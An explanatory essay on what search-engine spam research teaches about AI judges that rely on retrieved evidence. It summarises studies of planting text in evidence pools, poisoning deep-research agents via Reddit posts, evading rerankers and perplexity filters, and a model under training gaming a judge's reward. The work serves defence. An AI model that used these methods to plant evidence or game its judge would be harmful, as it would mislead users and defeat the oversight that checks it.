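# What search engine spam teaches about AI oversight that relies on retrieved evidence

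## AI judges that look things up, and what search spam is

A retrieval-based judge is an AI model that fetches documents before it decides whether another system's output is true or acceptable. Developers use AI judges because people can't read everything that chatbots and software agents produce, and a judge can grade thousands of answers at a fraction of the cost of human reviewers. The documents a judge can search are its evidence pool, which may be one company's closed library, an encyclopedia, or the open web.

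Anyone who can add to the documents an AI judge searches has some chance of influencing its verdict. Search engines have had this problem since the 1990s. A high ranking brings visitors and money, so people write pages and build links purely to rank highly. Search companies have been working since then on ways to find and demote those pages.

### Why a judge retrieves

A language model's stored knowledge ends when its training data does, and it is thin on obscure subjects even before that date. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) add in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that a judge lacking the relevant fact gives no sign that its verdict is unreliable. The problem is worse with long answers. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), even the best models of the time could not reliably check them from memory, because the models themselves made things up.

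Searching helps AI judges a lot, at least on trivia-like questions. Badshah and colleagues had a small judge skip cases where it was too unsure, so that at most about 20 percent of its verdicts would be wrong. On one set of questions, it could rule on 7 percent of the answers from memory and 82 percent when it also had three web results per question. When the answers came from a stronger model, the share the same judge could rule on rose only from 22 to 47 percent. Search results also made the judge less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases.

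### One claim from start to finish

Two systems show how the lookup works. Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. Song, Kim and Iyyer then built VeriScore to fix some of SAFE's faults (*VERISCORE*, 2024). Both are still in use. The oversight experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025) ran a modified SAFE on an AI model's answers to medical and legal cases, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

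An AI judge that looks things up first splits an answer into claims. For example, one GPT-4o answer that Song and colleagues examined included the claim that Indigenous women in Australia "were not fully enfranchised until much later." VeriScore works sentence by sentence, using a few neighbouring sentences as context so that it can replace a "she" or an "it" with a name. It keeps only claims about events or states that an outside source could confirm, and drops advice, opinion and fiction. SAFE splits up everything and filters afterwards, which produced "facts" such as "3.2 is a number." Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims 93 percent of the time. This step matters because no later stage checks a claim that is dropped here, and Song and colleagues found that SAFE's filter sometimes dropped checkable claims.

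The judge then needs a search query, which SAFE has a language model write. VeriScore sends the claim to Google unchanged, so the system under review has largely chosen the search terms. *SAGE* (2025), an earlier judge from Badshah's group, searches, summarises the results, and searches again if the evidence looks weak.

Google then looks the query up in an index, a stored copy of the pages its crawler has collected, arranged so that the engine can quickly find the ones containing a given word. Search engines rank the matching pages, usually by combining each page's relevance to the query with a general measure of its importance. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) gives a small example of a relevance score. If "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, its frequency is 0.2. If 4 of the 40 pages in the collection contain the word, its rarity is 40/4, or 10. Multiplying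 the two gives the page a score of 2 for the query "apple." Importance doesn't depend on the query, and engines often infer it from how many other pages link to the page.

Many newer systems use embedding search instead of matching words. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the system returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's.

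Search results change even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months and compared the old and new top-three lists. On average, 47 percent of the distinct pages across the two lists appeared on both for one set of questions, and 40 percent for another. The judge's error rate stayed within its limit, so in this case decent pages had mostly been replaced by other decent pages.

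VeriScore takes up to ten results and passes each one's title, link and snippet (the line or two of text that Google displays) to a language model, without opening the pages. For the Australian claim, one snippet gave the year 1962, six decades after other women could vote, and that was enough for a verdict of "supported." Low-ranked results, which a person might never scroll down to, count too. Human annotators found the first result informative for 35.6 percent of claims, and results six to nine informative for 27 to 29 percent.

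Most claims that fail do so for lack of evidence. When the annotators checked 320 claims against the search results, they found 55 percent supported, 2.8 percent contradicted and the rest inconclusive. One claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. VeriScore marked it unsupported because no snippet mentioned the tigers and the era together. Contradicted claims were so rare that Song and colleagues grouped them with inconclusive ones under a single "unsupported" label, so a reader of the final score can't tell a refuted claim from one for which the search failed to find evidence.

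Gaps in the evidence can also make a judge more likely to approve a wrong answer. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave four judges answers that cited an internet standard which a newer standard had replaced. With only the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors. The researchers then added a line from a register of replacements. The register contained no planted falsehood, but it lacked the relevant entry and so listed the old standard as in force. Gemini's catches fell to 1 of 24, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9, although the judges could still compare the two documents. Warning the models that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for these three, but also led to some false alarms. The test was small and covered only one kind of document.

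The last step is to act on the verdict. VeriScore combines its verdicts into a score for the whole answer. Precision P is the share of claims that the search supported. Recall R is the number of supported claims divided by K, the typical number of claims in answers of that kind, capped at 1. The score is 2PR/(P + R). With K at 21, a short answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 gets about 0.58, while a long one with 21 out of 30 gets about 0.82, despite its nine unsupported claims. Developers may publish such a score to compare models or use it as a reward in training. Other judges block an output or refer the case to a person.

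The effect of changing the evidence pool depends on the questions. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia alone and got similar results. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But the test questions were about well-known kinds of objects, which encyclopedias cover best.

### Judges that look up past cases

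Some judges retrieve precedents instead of facts. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reviews the behaviour of AI agents using records of past agent activity that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A language model identifies the setting, type of risk and agent behaviour in each record. The system groups similar records and picks a representative from each group; together, the representatives make up roughly a tenth of the records. The model then writes out the reasoning that leads to each representative's known label. For each new case, an embedding search finds the past cases with the most similar content, and a second pass reorders them by setting, risk and behaviour. The judge receives the best matches, with their reasoning, as worked examples. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge, the system reached 96.1 percent accuracy on an existing benchmark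 of agent records.

Class-RAG, a content moderation system from Meta, does something similar for requests to AI models. It retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones from a library of about 7,000, and a small language model classifies the new request using those four examples (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024). On one outside dataset, adding examples to the library raised the system's score from 0.229 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect. When moderators discover a new kind of harmful request, they can add examples that take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model takes days to weeks, but a bad entry would take effect just as fast.

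Both libraries are closed, so an outsider can't publish a page and wait for the judge to find it. That protection weakens if an operator refills the library from live traffic, because the users and agents under review would then supply material for later verdicts.

### What counts as web spam

The open web has no such gatekeeper. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define web spam as the result of any deliberate action meant to make a page seem more relevant or important than its true value deserves. In 2005 they searched a major engine for "Kaiser pharmacy," as someone might to find a branch of an American health provider. The second result was a page with a few lines of dictionary definitions. Its site had thousands of nearly identical pages, each linking to dozens of others.

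"True value" is the hard part of that definition, and the search engine optimization trade disputed it from the start. Optimizers help site owners rank higher, and some wanted to reserve the word "spam" for pages that turn up in searches on unrelated topics. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina apply it to anything intended to raise a page's ranking without improving the page, even when the page is on topic. They grant that some optimizers raise rankings by making pages clearer and better organised.

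They sort the methods into boosting and hiding. Boosting techniques change a page's score through either its relevance, which depends on the words on the page, or its importance, which depends on the links that point to it. Hiding techniques conceal the boosting from visitors and search company staff without affecting the score. Examples include text in the same colour as the background and cloaking, where a site serves a search engine or AI system different content from what people see. Wu and Davison (2006), in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, use a flatter division into content spam, link spam and page-hiding spam, but the older split is more informative about purpose because it separates methods aimed at the ranking algorithm from those aimed at people who might object.

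Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used three samples from 2002 and 2003 to estimate that 10 to 15 percent of web content was spam. Spam made up 6.9 and 8.1 percent of pages in two of the samples and 18 percent of sites in the third. The estimate is rough because the third sample deliberately included far more high-ranking sites than a random sample would.

### Where the distortion comes from

Most web spam comes from outsiders who want something from searchers. The organisers of AIRWeb, the first international workshop on the subject, held in 2005, pointed to the hundreds of millions of searches made each day as the incentive. The programme also included a paper titled "Web Spam, Propaganda and Trust," so the motives under discussion went beyond money. Extra pages cost almost nothing to make, as Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* notes, and the web has no central authority to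 vouch for any of them. Spammers may never have heard of AI judges, but their pages still end up in the evidence those judges retrieve.

The party being judged has a more direct interest in the verdict. In web search, the page competing for a high rank is also the text the engine scores. A retrieval-based judge checks an answer against separate documents, which the answer's author may or may not be able to affect. The author always has some influence over the wording of its own claims, and with a system like VeriScore that wording also affects the search.

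Training can undermine a check without anyone intending it. If a model is rewarded whenever its answer passes, training reinforces whatever passes, whether or not it is true. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in rewards based on a judging model's preferences. Removing spam from the evidence pool would help against outsiders but do little about this problem, which can arise even when every retrieved page is honest.

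Planted text is anything someone places in the evidence pool to change what a system retrieves or concludes. Some of it contains instructions to the model, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, and developers have made progress against this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a resistance rate of 99.79 percent in internal tests, up from 96.23 percent. In an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that an attack would succeed at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5 percent, compared with 27 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

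Those tests measure whether a model obeys commands it should ignore. False statements pose a different problem because they contain no command, and a judge retrieves documents in order to use what they state. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong evidence alone by swapping every label in Class-RAG's library, so that safe examples were marked "unsafe" and unsafe ones "safe". The system then changed its verdict on 99.49 percent of the safe requests but only 12.29 percent of the unsafe ones. The researchers attributed the lower figure to the underlying model's safety training. Swapping every label is an extreme case, and a few planted pages could not corrupt a large pool nearly as much.

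The comparison with search engines has a limit. A search engine ranks pages for people, who can skip a dubious result or check other sources. An AI judge issues a decision, often without anyone looking at the pages behind it. Research on web spam mostly measures how high bad pages rank. That is relevant to exposure, the share of runs in which planted text is retrieved and shown to the model, but we can't use it to predict what the model will conclude from the text.

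## How planted text reaches the judge

Planted text can affect a retrieval-based judge only if someone puts it where the judge searches and one of the judge's queries retrieves it. Anyone could put up a page on the early web, so spammers worked mostly on getting their pages retrieved, starting with the words on the page.

### Keyword stuffing

Early search engines scored a page higher the more often it used a word from the query. In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, a page scores 2 for "apple" when 6 of its 30 words are "apple." If the page's author changed nine more words to "apple," the score would rise to 5 and the page would become less useful. An engine that counted uses without dividing by the page's length would be even easier to manipulate, because 100 uses would score 100 times as much as one.

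Spammers repeated words in the text, titles and addresses of their pages. They also filled the keywords tag, a list of topics in a page's code that visitors never see. By 2005 search engines gave that tag little weight or ignored it, so honest site owners could no longer rely on it either.

BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s that is still in wide use, greatly reduces the reward for repetition. The idea behind it is that a word's first few uses show what a page is about, and later uses add almost no information. Leaving out page length, a word that appears n times contributes

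n × (k1 + 1) / (n + k1)

multiplied by the word's rarity. The setting k1, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly the benefit levels off. With k1 at 1.2, one use scores 1.0, ten uses score 1.96, and a hundred uses score 2.17. No amount of repetition can push the score past 2.2.

The cap also favors pages that use more of the query's words. Suppose a query has two equally rare words. A page that uses each of them three times scores 3.14, while a page that uses only one of them, a hundred times, scores 2.17. The full formula also adjusts for page length. At a typical setting, a word used once on a page of twice the average length scores 0.71 instead of 1.0, so padding a page with repeated words makes its other words count for less.

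A page can still rank well under BM25 by using every word of the query a few times, as an honest page on the subject would. The formula doesn't account for whether the page is true.

### What embedding search changes

Stuffing can also work against embedding search, which compares meanings instead of counting words. Tamber and Lin (2025) tested this in *Illusions of Relevance* with five embedding models and a collection of millions of web passages. They inserted a search query into random passages that were otherwise unrelated to it, then checked how each passage ranked for that query. Inserting the query once put the passage in the top five in 0 to 18 percent of cases, depending on the model. Inserting it three times did so in 34 to 47 percent of cases.

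That test favors the spammer because Tamber and Lin inserted the exact query. An outsider can rarely predict how an AI judge will phrase its search. The system under review can predict this more easily, at least with a judge like VeriScore, which searches for each claim in the system's own words.

Tamber and Lin also asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant the altered passages were. It never rated a random passage as highly relevant, even when the query was repeated in it. But when the researchers added one unrelated sentence to the beginning of relevant passages, GPT-4o gave 53 percent of them a perfect score and rated 98 percent at least highly relevant. These ratings are partly defensible, since the passages still answer the query, but they mean that a relevance check will let an added sentence through if the text around it is good. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*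 (2025) and *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) both found that other models are easier to fool with query words alone.

### Pages that anyone can edit

A spammer can write on a page that already ranks well instead of trying to get a new one to rank. Buying expired domains and renting space on reputable sites are other ways to exploit an existing page's standing. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described spam in blog comments, message boards, guest books and wikis in 2005, when some bloggers were already sharing lists of the web addresses that spammers advertised. Comment spammers at the time mainly wanted the links, but an AI system that retrieves the page also reads the comment itself.

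In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much this matters for deep-research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches on a question and then write a report with citations. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a good brunch. They chose topics where people value advice from other users and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't describe web searches in general.

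Three of the agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, were open-source systems that used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. User-generated content, meaning pages the public can write on, made up 16.7 to 23.4 percent of the web addresses they retrieved. The count covered eight platforms, and Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated addresses for each agent.

The agents wrote their own search queries, which varied from run to run, but they kept finding the same pages. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved some user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products (the agents read only a video's title, description and any comments). Someone who wants to influence the answers on a topic therefore doesn't need to guess the query. Repeated pages were most common for cancelling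 subscriptions. For weight-loss supplements, no agent found more than one repeated page, probably because health authorities' sites dominate those results.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the questions through two commercial agents, but could see only the final citations. User-generated content made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may retrieve few such pages, or it may read them and cite something else.

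### What one altered page did

The researchers then tested planted text on the three open-source agents without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the search engine's results before they reached the agent. For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-generated page the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up, the software added about 13 words to its snippet, recommending a business or product the researchers had invented. Otherwise, the agent saw unaltered results.

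| Agent | Exposure | Share of all reports naming the invention | Share of exposed reports naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The study's abstract loosely describes 38 to 51 percent as the share of generated reports that cited the planted text. Those figures are the share of exposed reports that named the invention. Across all reports, the share was 22 to 37 percent. Because no report named the invention without exposure, the overall share equals the exposure rate multiplied by the share among exposed reports. For Co-STORM, 60.6 percent times 50.6 percent gives 30.7 percent.

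Results varied by topic. Co-STORM named the invented roadside assistance company in 67 percent of its exposed reports, and STORM named it in all of its exposed reports. STORM never named the invented cryptocurrency, and no other agent named it in more than 30 percent of exposed reports. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model responds more cautiously to an unknown cryptocurrency. The two supplement topics had almost no exposure because the agents rarely retrieved the same user-generated page twice.

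Surrounding the planted text with more genuine text offered only limited protection. In another test, the agents received entire Reddit threads instead of snippets, and the researchers altered three pages per topic, putting the planted text at the end of each thread. The planted text made up only 0.5 to 3.9 percent of everything the agents retrieved, but they still named the invention in 30 to 53 percent of exposed reports.

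Some evidence suggests that people already do this. After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised they were a target and changed their moderation practices. Zhang and colleagues followed up with 460 questions adapted from posts on supplement forums. Exposure was 21.5 percent, and 10 percent of all reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. The real figures would be lower if planted posts were removed quickly, but the study didn't measure how long they survive before moderators remove them or search engines act (Google has rules against user-generated spam).

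The exposure figures are the more useful ones for AI judges. VeriScore also works from Google snippets, so an altered snippet would reach it in much the same way. But a report on restaurants can add a name without dropping any others, while a judge has to decide whether a claim is supported, based on the altered snippet and up to nine other results, so we can't assume that half of exposed verdicts would change.

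### Blocking and filtering

The simplest defence is to ignore pages that the public can edit. Zhang and colleagues stopped Co-STORM from using any of the eight platforms, which removed about 2 of the 12.5 addresses it retrieved per question. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements. An AI grader's average score for report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

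The abstract nevertheless states that blocking degrades quality. Zhang and colleagues explain that their measures are insensitive because the quality score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and it could miss the loss of first-hand experience that only forum users have. That caution is fair, but it leaves unknown how much quality would suffer. For a judge checking dates or court rulings, the loss may well be small. Blocking would also miss any editable site that isn't on the list.

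Another common defence is to filter out text with high perplexity, which means text that a language model predicts poorly, such as garbled text. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary snippets of the same length. The planted snippets had lower perplexity on average, because a language model had written the additions and ordinary people had written the posts. A perplexity filter would therefore have removed genuine posts first. The best of the three such measures they tried separated the two groups with a score of 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

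Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. Their unaltered documents had an average perplexity of 143. Documents containing word strings that a computer had optimised for retrieval often scored far higher, in one case above 12,000, and a filter can catch those. Documents with fluent planted text scored between 53 and 119, below the average for unaltered documents.

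Zhang and colleagues also considered having a language model screen each retrieved page. They estimated that this would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls if it covered only user-generated content, and 33 to 61 percent if it covered every page, but they didn't test how well it would work. They also tried to spot manipulated reports by comparing each one with the report the same agent had written for the same question without planted text. The manipulated and clean reports were more alike than clean reports on different questions from the same topic, which is unsurprising when only a sentence or two has changed. In practice, an operator would have no clean report to compare against.

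### Chunking and reranking

In the setups described so far, planted text reaches the model fairly easily, but many systems add steps that it must get through first. They split documents into short passages called chunks and search those instead of whole pages. A second model, the reranker, then reads each candidate chunk together with the query and reorders the list, and only the top few chunks go any further.

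Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how chunking and reranking affect three earlier methods of planting text. Without either step, the model gave the planted answer 84 to 96 percent of the time. Adding both reduced this to between 12 and 37 percent. The earlier methods had tuned each document as a whole to match the query, so splitting it up weakened the match. When chunks were 128 characters long, the best chunk typically kept about a third of the document's similarity to the query. Rerankers also rank a passage higher if it answers the question by itself, which most of the chunks didn't.

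The protection disappears when someone writes text with these steps in mind. Nie and colleagues found that text adapted to the whole process succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Four published defences lowered that rate only to between 65 and 86 percent. Rerankers were also unreliable in Tamber and Lin's tests. When the candidates included a random passage containing three copies of the query, four rerankers placed it in the top five in 42 to 61 percent of cases.

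The Cornell results fit this. Of the three open-source agents, only OmniThink splits pages into chunks and keeps those most similar to the section it is writing, and it named the invention least often. But the planted text was a short recommendation that made sense alone, so chunking could do little to disrupt it.

### Which settings matter most

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared the main design choices using 432 versions of a question-answering system, one for each combination of two question sets, three search methods, three numbers of results, three arrangements of the evidence pool, two chunk sizes, two amounts of chunk overlap, and two language models. Each question had a planted passage supporting a wrong answer.

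The search method had the largest effect on exposure. BM25, which matches words, was the most exposed. Embedding search lowered exposure by about 4 percentage points on average, and a method that follows connections between related documents lowered it by 17. The gap might be smaller with other text, because the planted passages closely matched the wording of the questions, which made them easier for BM25 to find.

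Retrieving five results instead of two raised exposure by 9 points. Retrieving fewer results to limit exposure could also remove useful evidence for judges like VeriScore, which get some of it from low-ranked results.

The choice of language model had the largest effect on the final answer. The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, gave the planted answer 17 percentage points more often than Llama 4 Scout and declined to answer 8 points less often. With only two models, we can't tell whether its greater willingness to answer made it give the planted answer more often, but the result is consistent with the idea that abstaining protects a judge.

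Adding a second, clean database made the planted answer about 4 points less likely, and placing planted text in both databases made it 6 points more likely. The second database was a copy of the first, so the 4-point drop came from clean passages taking some of the few places among the retrieved passages. An independent source might help more, but the study didn't test one.

Pereira and colleagues found that using chunks of 512 or 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) made almost no difference. Both sizes are several times longer than the chunks Nie and colleagues tested, and a planted paragraph fits comfortably in either, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Pereira and colleagues didn't test reranking.

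Some researchers have tried to make the search step harder to manipulate. Pathmanathan and colleagues divide each document into fragments, compute an embedding for each one, and average the embeddings in different combinations. Suppose a document has five fragments, two of them altered, and the system averages three at a time. Nine of the ten possible combinations include at least one altered fragment, but only three include both. If one altered fragment isn't enough to pull the average towards the query, the other seven combinations still rank the document correctly, and so does a majority vote. A second method masks short stretches of a document one at a time. If hiding a few words sharply reduces the document's similarity to the query, those words were probably put there to get it retrieved.

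Both methods worked against all four kinds of planted text in the study, with a modest loss of good documents. But Pathmanathan and colleagues state that the methods can't reject a relevant falsehood, because retrieval measures relevance. If the query asks for the capital of France, the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" is highly relevant, and no part of it looks out of place. The judge has to reject such falsehoods later, when it compares sources.

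### Data voids

Comparing sources only works if there is more than one to compare. *Poisoning the Well*, a research post from the software company Salesforce, shows what can happen when there are few. The researchers asked search agents questions that each described something through several obscure clues, and had them search a pool of more than 100,000 clean documents. For each question, they then planted one page that appeared to satisfy every clue. The larger agent gave the planted answer 22.9 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9 to 9.0 percent.

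When the researchers put the planted page directly into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer about 80 percent of the time. They also made fewer searches and reported more confidence than without it. An operator who uses a judge's stated confidence to choose cases for human review would miss many of these errors. Salesforce has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI agents and a product for protecting them, but the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat.

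Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine, and the researcher danah boyd use the term "data void" for a search that has little good material to return. Their report *Data Voids* (2019) describes several ways one can arise. Breaking news creates a void when people suddenly search for a name that almost nobody had written about. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people spread false claims about the gunman's politics before reporters had published much. Some groups create voids deliberately by inventing a phrase, filling the web with pages that use it, and then getting the public to search for it. Voids also form around old terms that careful writers have abandoned, and around topics where opposing groups use different words and so find different pages.

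Long before this opportunity had a name, spammers were exploiting it by filling pages with whole dictionaries. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina observed in 2005 that these pages ranked well for queries containing rare words. Only a couple of pages were relevant to such a query, so even a weak spam page could appear near the top.

When little serious writing exists on a question, an AI system can be misled without any spammer. In 2024, Google's AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews, told a user to eat rocks. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explained that hardly anyone had written seriously about the question, but a geology software company's website had republished a satirical article on it. The summaries also recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, advice that Zhang and colleagues trace to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

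Data voids are a particular problem for AI judges because a judge most needs to search on obscure or new subjects, which have the fewest competing pages. When a search finds no pages about a claim, VeriScore safely labels it "unsupported," but a single planted page can change that verdict to "supported."

The page may also last a long time. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history. Nobody exposed the articles for over a decade, and a judge that could search only that encyclopedia would have treated them as evidence.

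### The Pravda network

The best-known claim that someone is planting text for AI systems on a large scale concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attract few human readers, the project suggested that their real audience is AI models, and called the practice "LLM grooming."

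In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

Later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues instead found little sign of successful grooming. They questioned four chatbots and found that 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. Most of the answers that mentioned the sites included a warning that the material was unverified or disputed. The references mostly appeared on narrow subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered, so the researchers concluded that the chatbots were running into data voids.

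They also objected to NewsGuard's method. NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts, and two-thirds of them either assumed the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to help spread it. Every prompt concerned a claim the network was known to push. The 33 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. A third study, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in October 2025, found links to Russian state-attributed sources in 18 percent of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine, and more often when the question was loaded. But that count included state media as well as the Pravda network, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

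None of these studies shows that the network changed what a model learned in training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article most likely found it through a live search, and a data void is enough to explain that. Alyukov and colleagues give the better account of how often this happens to ordinary users. An AI judge differs from those users because it searches for claims in someone else's wording. If a claim is false and comes from the network, the judge's query will resemble NewsGuard's leading questions, and the pages that match it best may be the network's own.

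## Authority scores and how they were faked

From the late 1990s, search engines relied heavily on links to estimate a page's importance. A page's author controlled its words but was supposed to have little control over who linked to it. Spammers soon learned to create links too, and researchers began looking for ways to tell which links came from trustworthy sources. An AI judge that gives more weight to reputable sources also has to tell real reputations from faked ones.

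### PageRank

The best-known link score is PageRank, which Google's founders and two colleagues described in 1998. A page scores well if pages that themselves score well link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula as

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to page p. ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. At that value, each page passes on 85 percent of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives a fixed 0.15/N, even if nobody links to it. Because the scores depend on each other, a computer starts with rough values and repeats the calculation, typically about 20 times, until the order of the pages settles.

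PageRank gives every page a fixed amount of score, including new pages that nobody will ever read, which made it easier to spam than many people first thought. They had considered it highly resistant because changing a few links in one part of the web barely affects the scores overall.

### The arithmetic of a link farm

A link farm is a group of pages created to raise a target page's score by linking to it. Each page in the farm receives a fixed amount of score and passes most of it to the target.

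Suppose k pages link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. If the target's score is t, each farm page gets αt/k from the target plus its fixed amount, (1 − α)/N. The target collects a share α of all k of those scores and adds its own fixed amount:

t = α²t + (1 − α)(αk + 1)/N

Solving for t gives

t = (αk + 1)/((1 + α)N)

With α at 0.85 and 1,000 farm pages, the target scores about 460 times the uniform share, 1/N. With no outgoing links, it would score about 128 times that share. The target scores higher when it links back to the farm pages because they return most of the score it passes to them.

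Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved in *Link Spam Alliances* (2005) that no other arrangement of the same pages gives a single target a higher score. Spammers could do better by cooperating. If two farms of 1,000 pages each link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links back to the farm pages, each target reaches 851 times the uniform share. A link from outside the farm that passes on a score of 1/N helps as much as six or seven extra farm pages.

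Link farms reached the top of the rankings. In a paper at the AIRWeb workshop, Baeza-Yates, Castillo and López cite a study of 100 million pages in which 11 of the top 20 by PageRank were pornographic, all lifted by this kind of pooling. They also calculated that a group of pages with almost no links from outside can raise its combined score up to about sevenfold if its pages link to one another, while a well-connected group gains much less.

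### TrustRank

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen designed TrustRank around the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. The method starts by choosing candidate pages, called seeds, from which many other pages can be reached by following links. To find them, it runs PageRank with every link reversed. An expert then checks the candidates and keeps the good ones. Finally, trust spreads outward from those seeds:

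t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t is the list of all pages' trust scores, and T describes how each page divides its score among its links. The list d gives every good seed an equal share and every other page zero. This is the PageRank formula, except that only the seeds receive the fixed amount.

The researchers illustrate the difficulty with a tiny web of four good pages and three bad ones. They begin with a cruder rule that counts every page within a certain number of links of a good seed as trusted. An expert has checked pages 1, 3 and 6 and found only 1 and 3 good. Within one link, three pages are trusted, all of them good. Within two links, all four good pages are trusted, and precision, the share of trusted pages that are good, is still 1. Within three links, a link from page 4, which is good, adds page 5, which is bad, and precision drops to 4/5.

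TrustRank weakens trust at each step and splits it among a page's links, which limits the damage but can't eliminate it. In an example where pages 2 and 4 are the good seeds, page 4 scores 0.15. Its only link goes to page 5, a bad page, which gets 85 percent of that score, or about 0.13. Page 3 is good but gets 0.12, and page 1 is good but gets zero because no page links to it.

### The test on 31 million sites

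Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on everything the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, grouped into 31 million sites. Many of the most promising seed candidates were spam, because spammers had copied entire web directories, so their pages linked to many good sites. The researchers kept only candidates listed in a major directory, checked 1,250 by hand, and accepted 178. Each accepted site had an identifiable institution behind it, such as a government body, university or company, which made it less likely to deteriorate soon.

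To measure the results, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 levels. The top level had 86 sites, the next 665, and the lowest about 5 million. They sampled 50 sites from each level and could classify 748 of the 1,000; 135 of those 748 were spam. They then sorted all the sites by TrustRank into levels of the same sizes.

Almost 20 percent of the sampled sites in PageRank's second-highest level were spam, and the share peaked at 50 percent in the ninth and tenth levels. TrustRank's top five levels contained virtually no spam. TrustRank moved spam sites from PageRank's second level down by seven levels on average, while most good sites kept their places.

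TrustRank's results were weaker further down the ranking. In its eleventh level, 31 percent of the usable sample was spam. Across the top ten levels, 86 percent of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82 percent of the whole sample, and those levels contained only 55 percent of the good sites. TrustRank was therefore good at producing a short list of safe sites but much worse at sorting the rest. One of the researchers, who had learned from spam experts at a search company, did all the labelling, so the figures depend on his judgement.

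### Borrowing trust

The link farm from earlier gets nothing under TrustRank. None of its pages is a seed, so the fixed amount that it used to collect is zero. If λ is the trust that reaches the target through outside links, the target's score becomes

t = αλ/(1 − α²)

or about 3.06λ. The number of farm pages no longer appears in the formula. Without a link that carries trust, a farm of a million pages scores zero. Once a trusted page links to the target, the farm does help, because it keeps the trust circulating instead of letting it leak away, but one farm page does this as well as a thousand.

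Spammers who wanted trust therefore had to get it from other people's sites, and they already had several ways to do that. They posted links in blog comments. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also describe spammers submitting sites to web directories whose editors didn't check carefully. Some spammers published copies of useful material, such as computer manuals, and hid links to their spam in it. People then linked to the manuals and unknowingly passed trust on to the spam.

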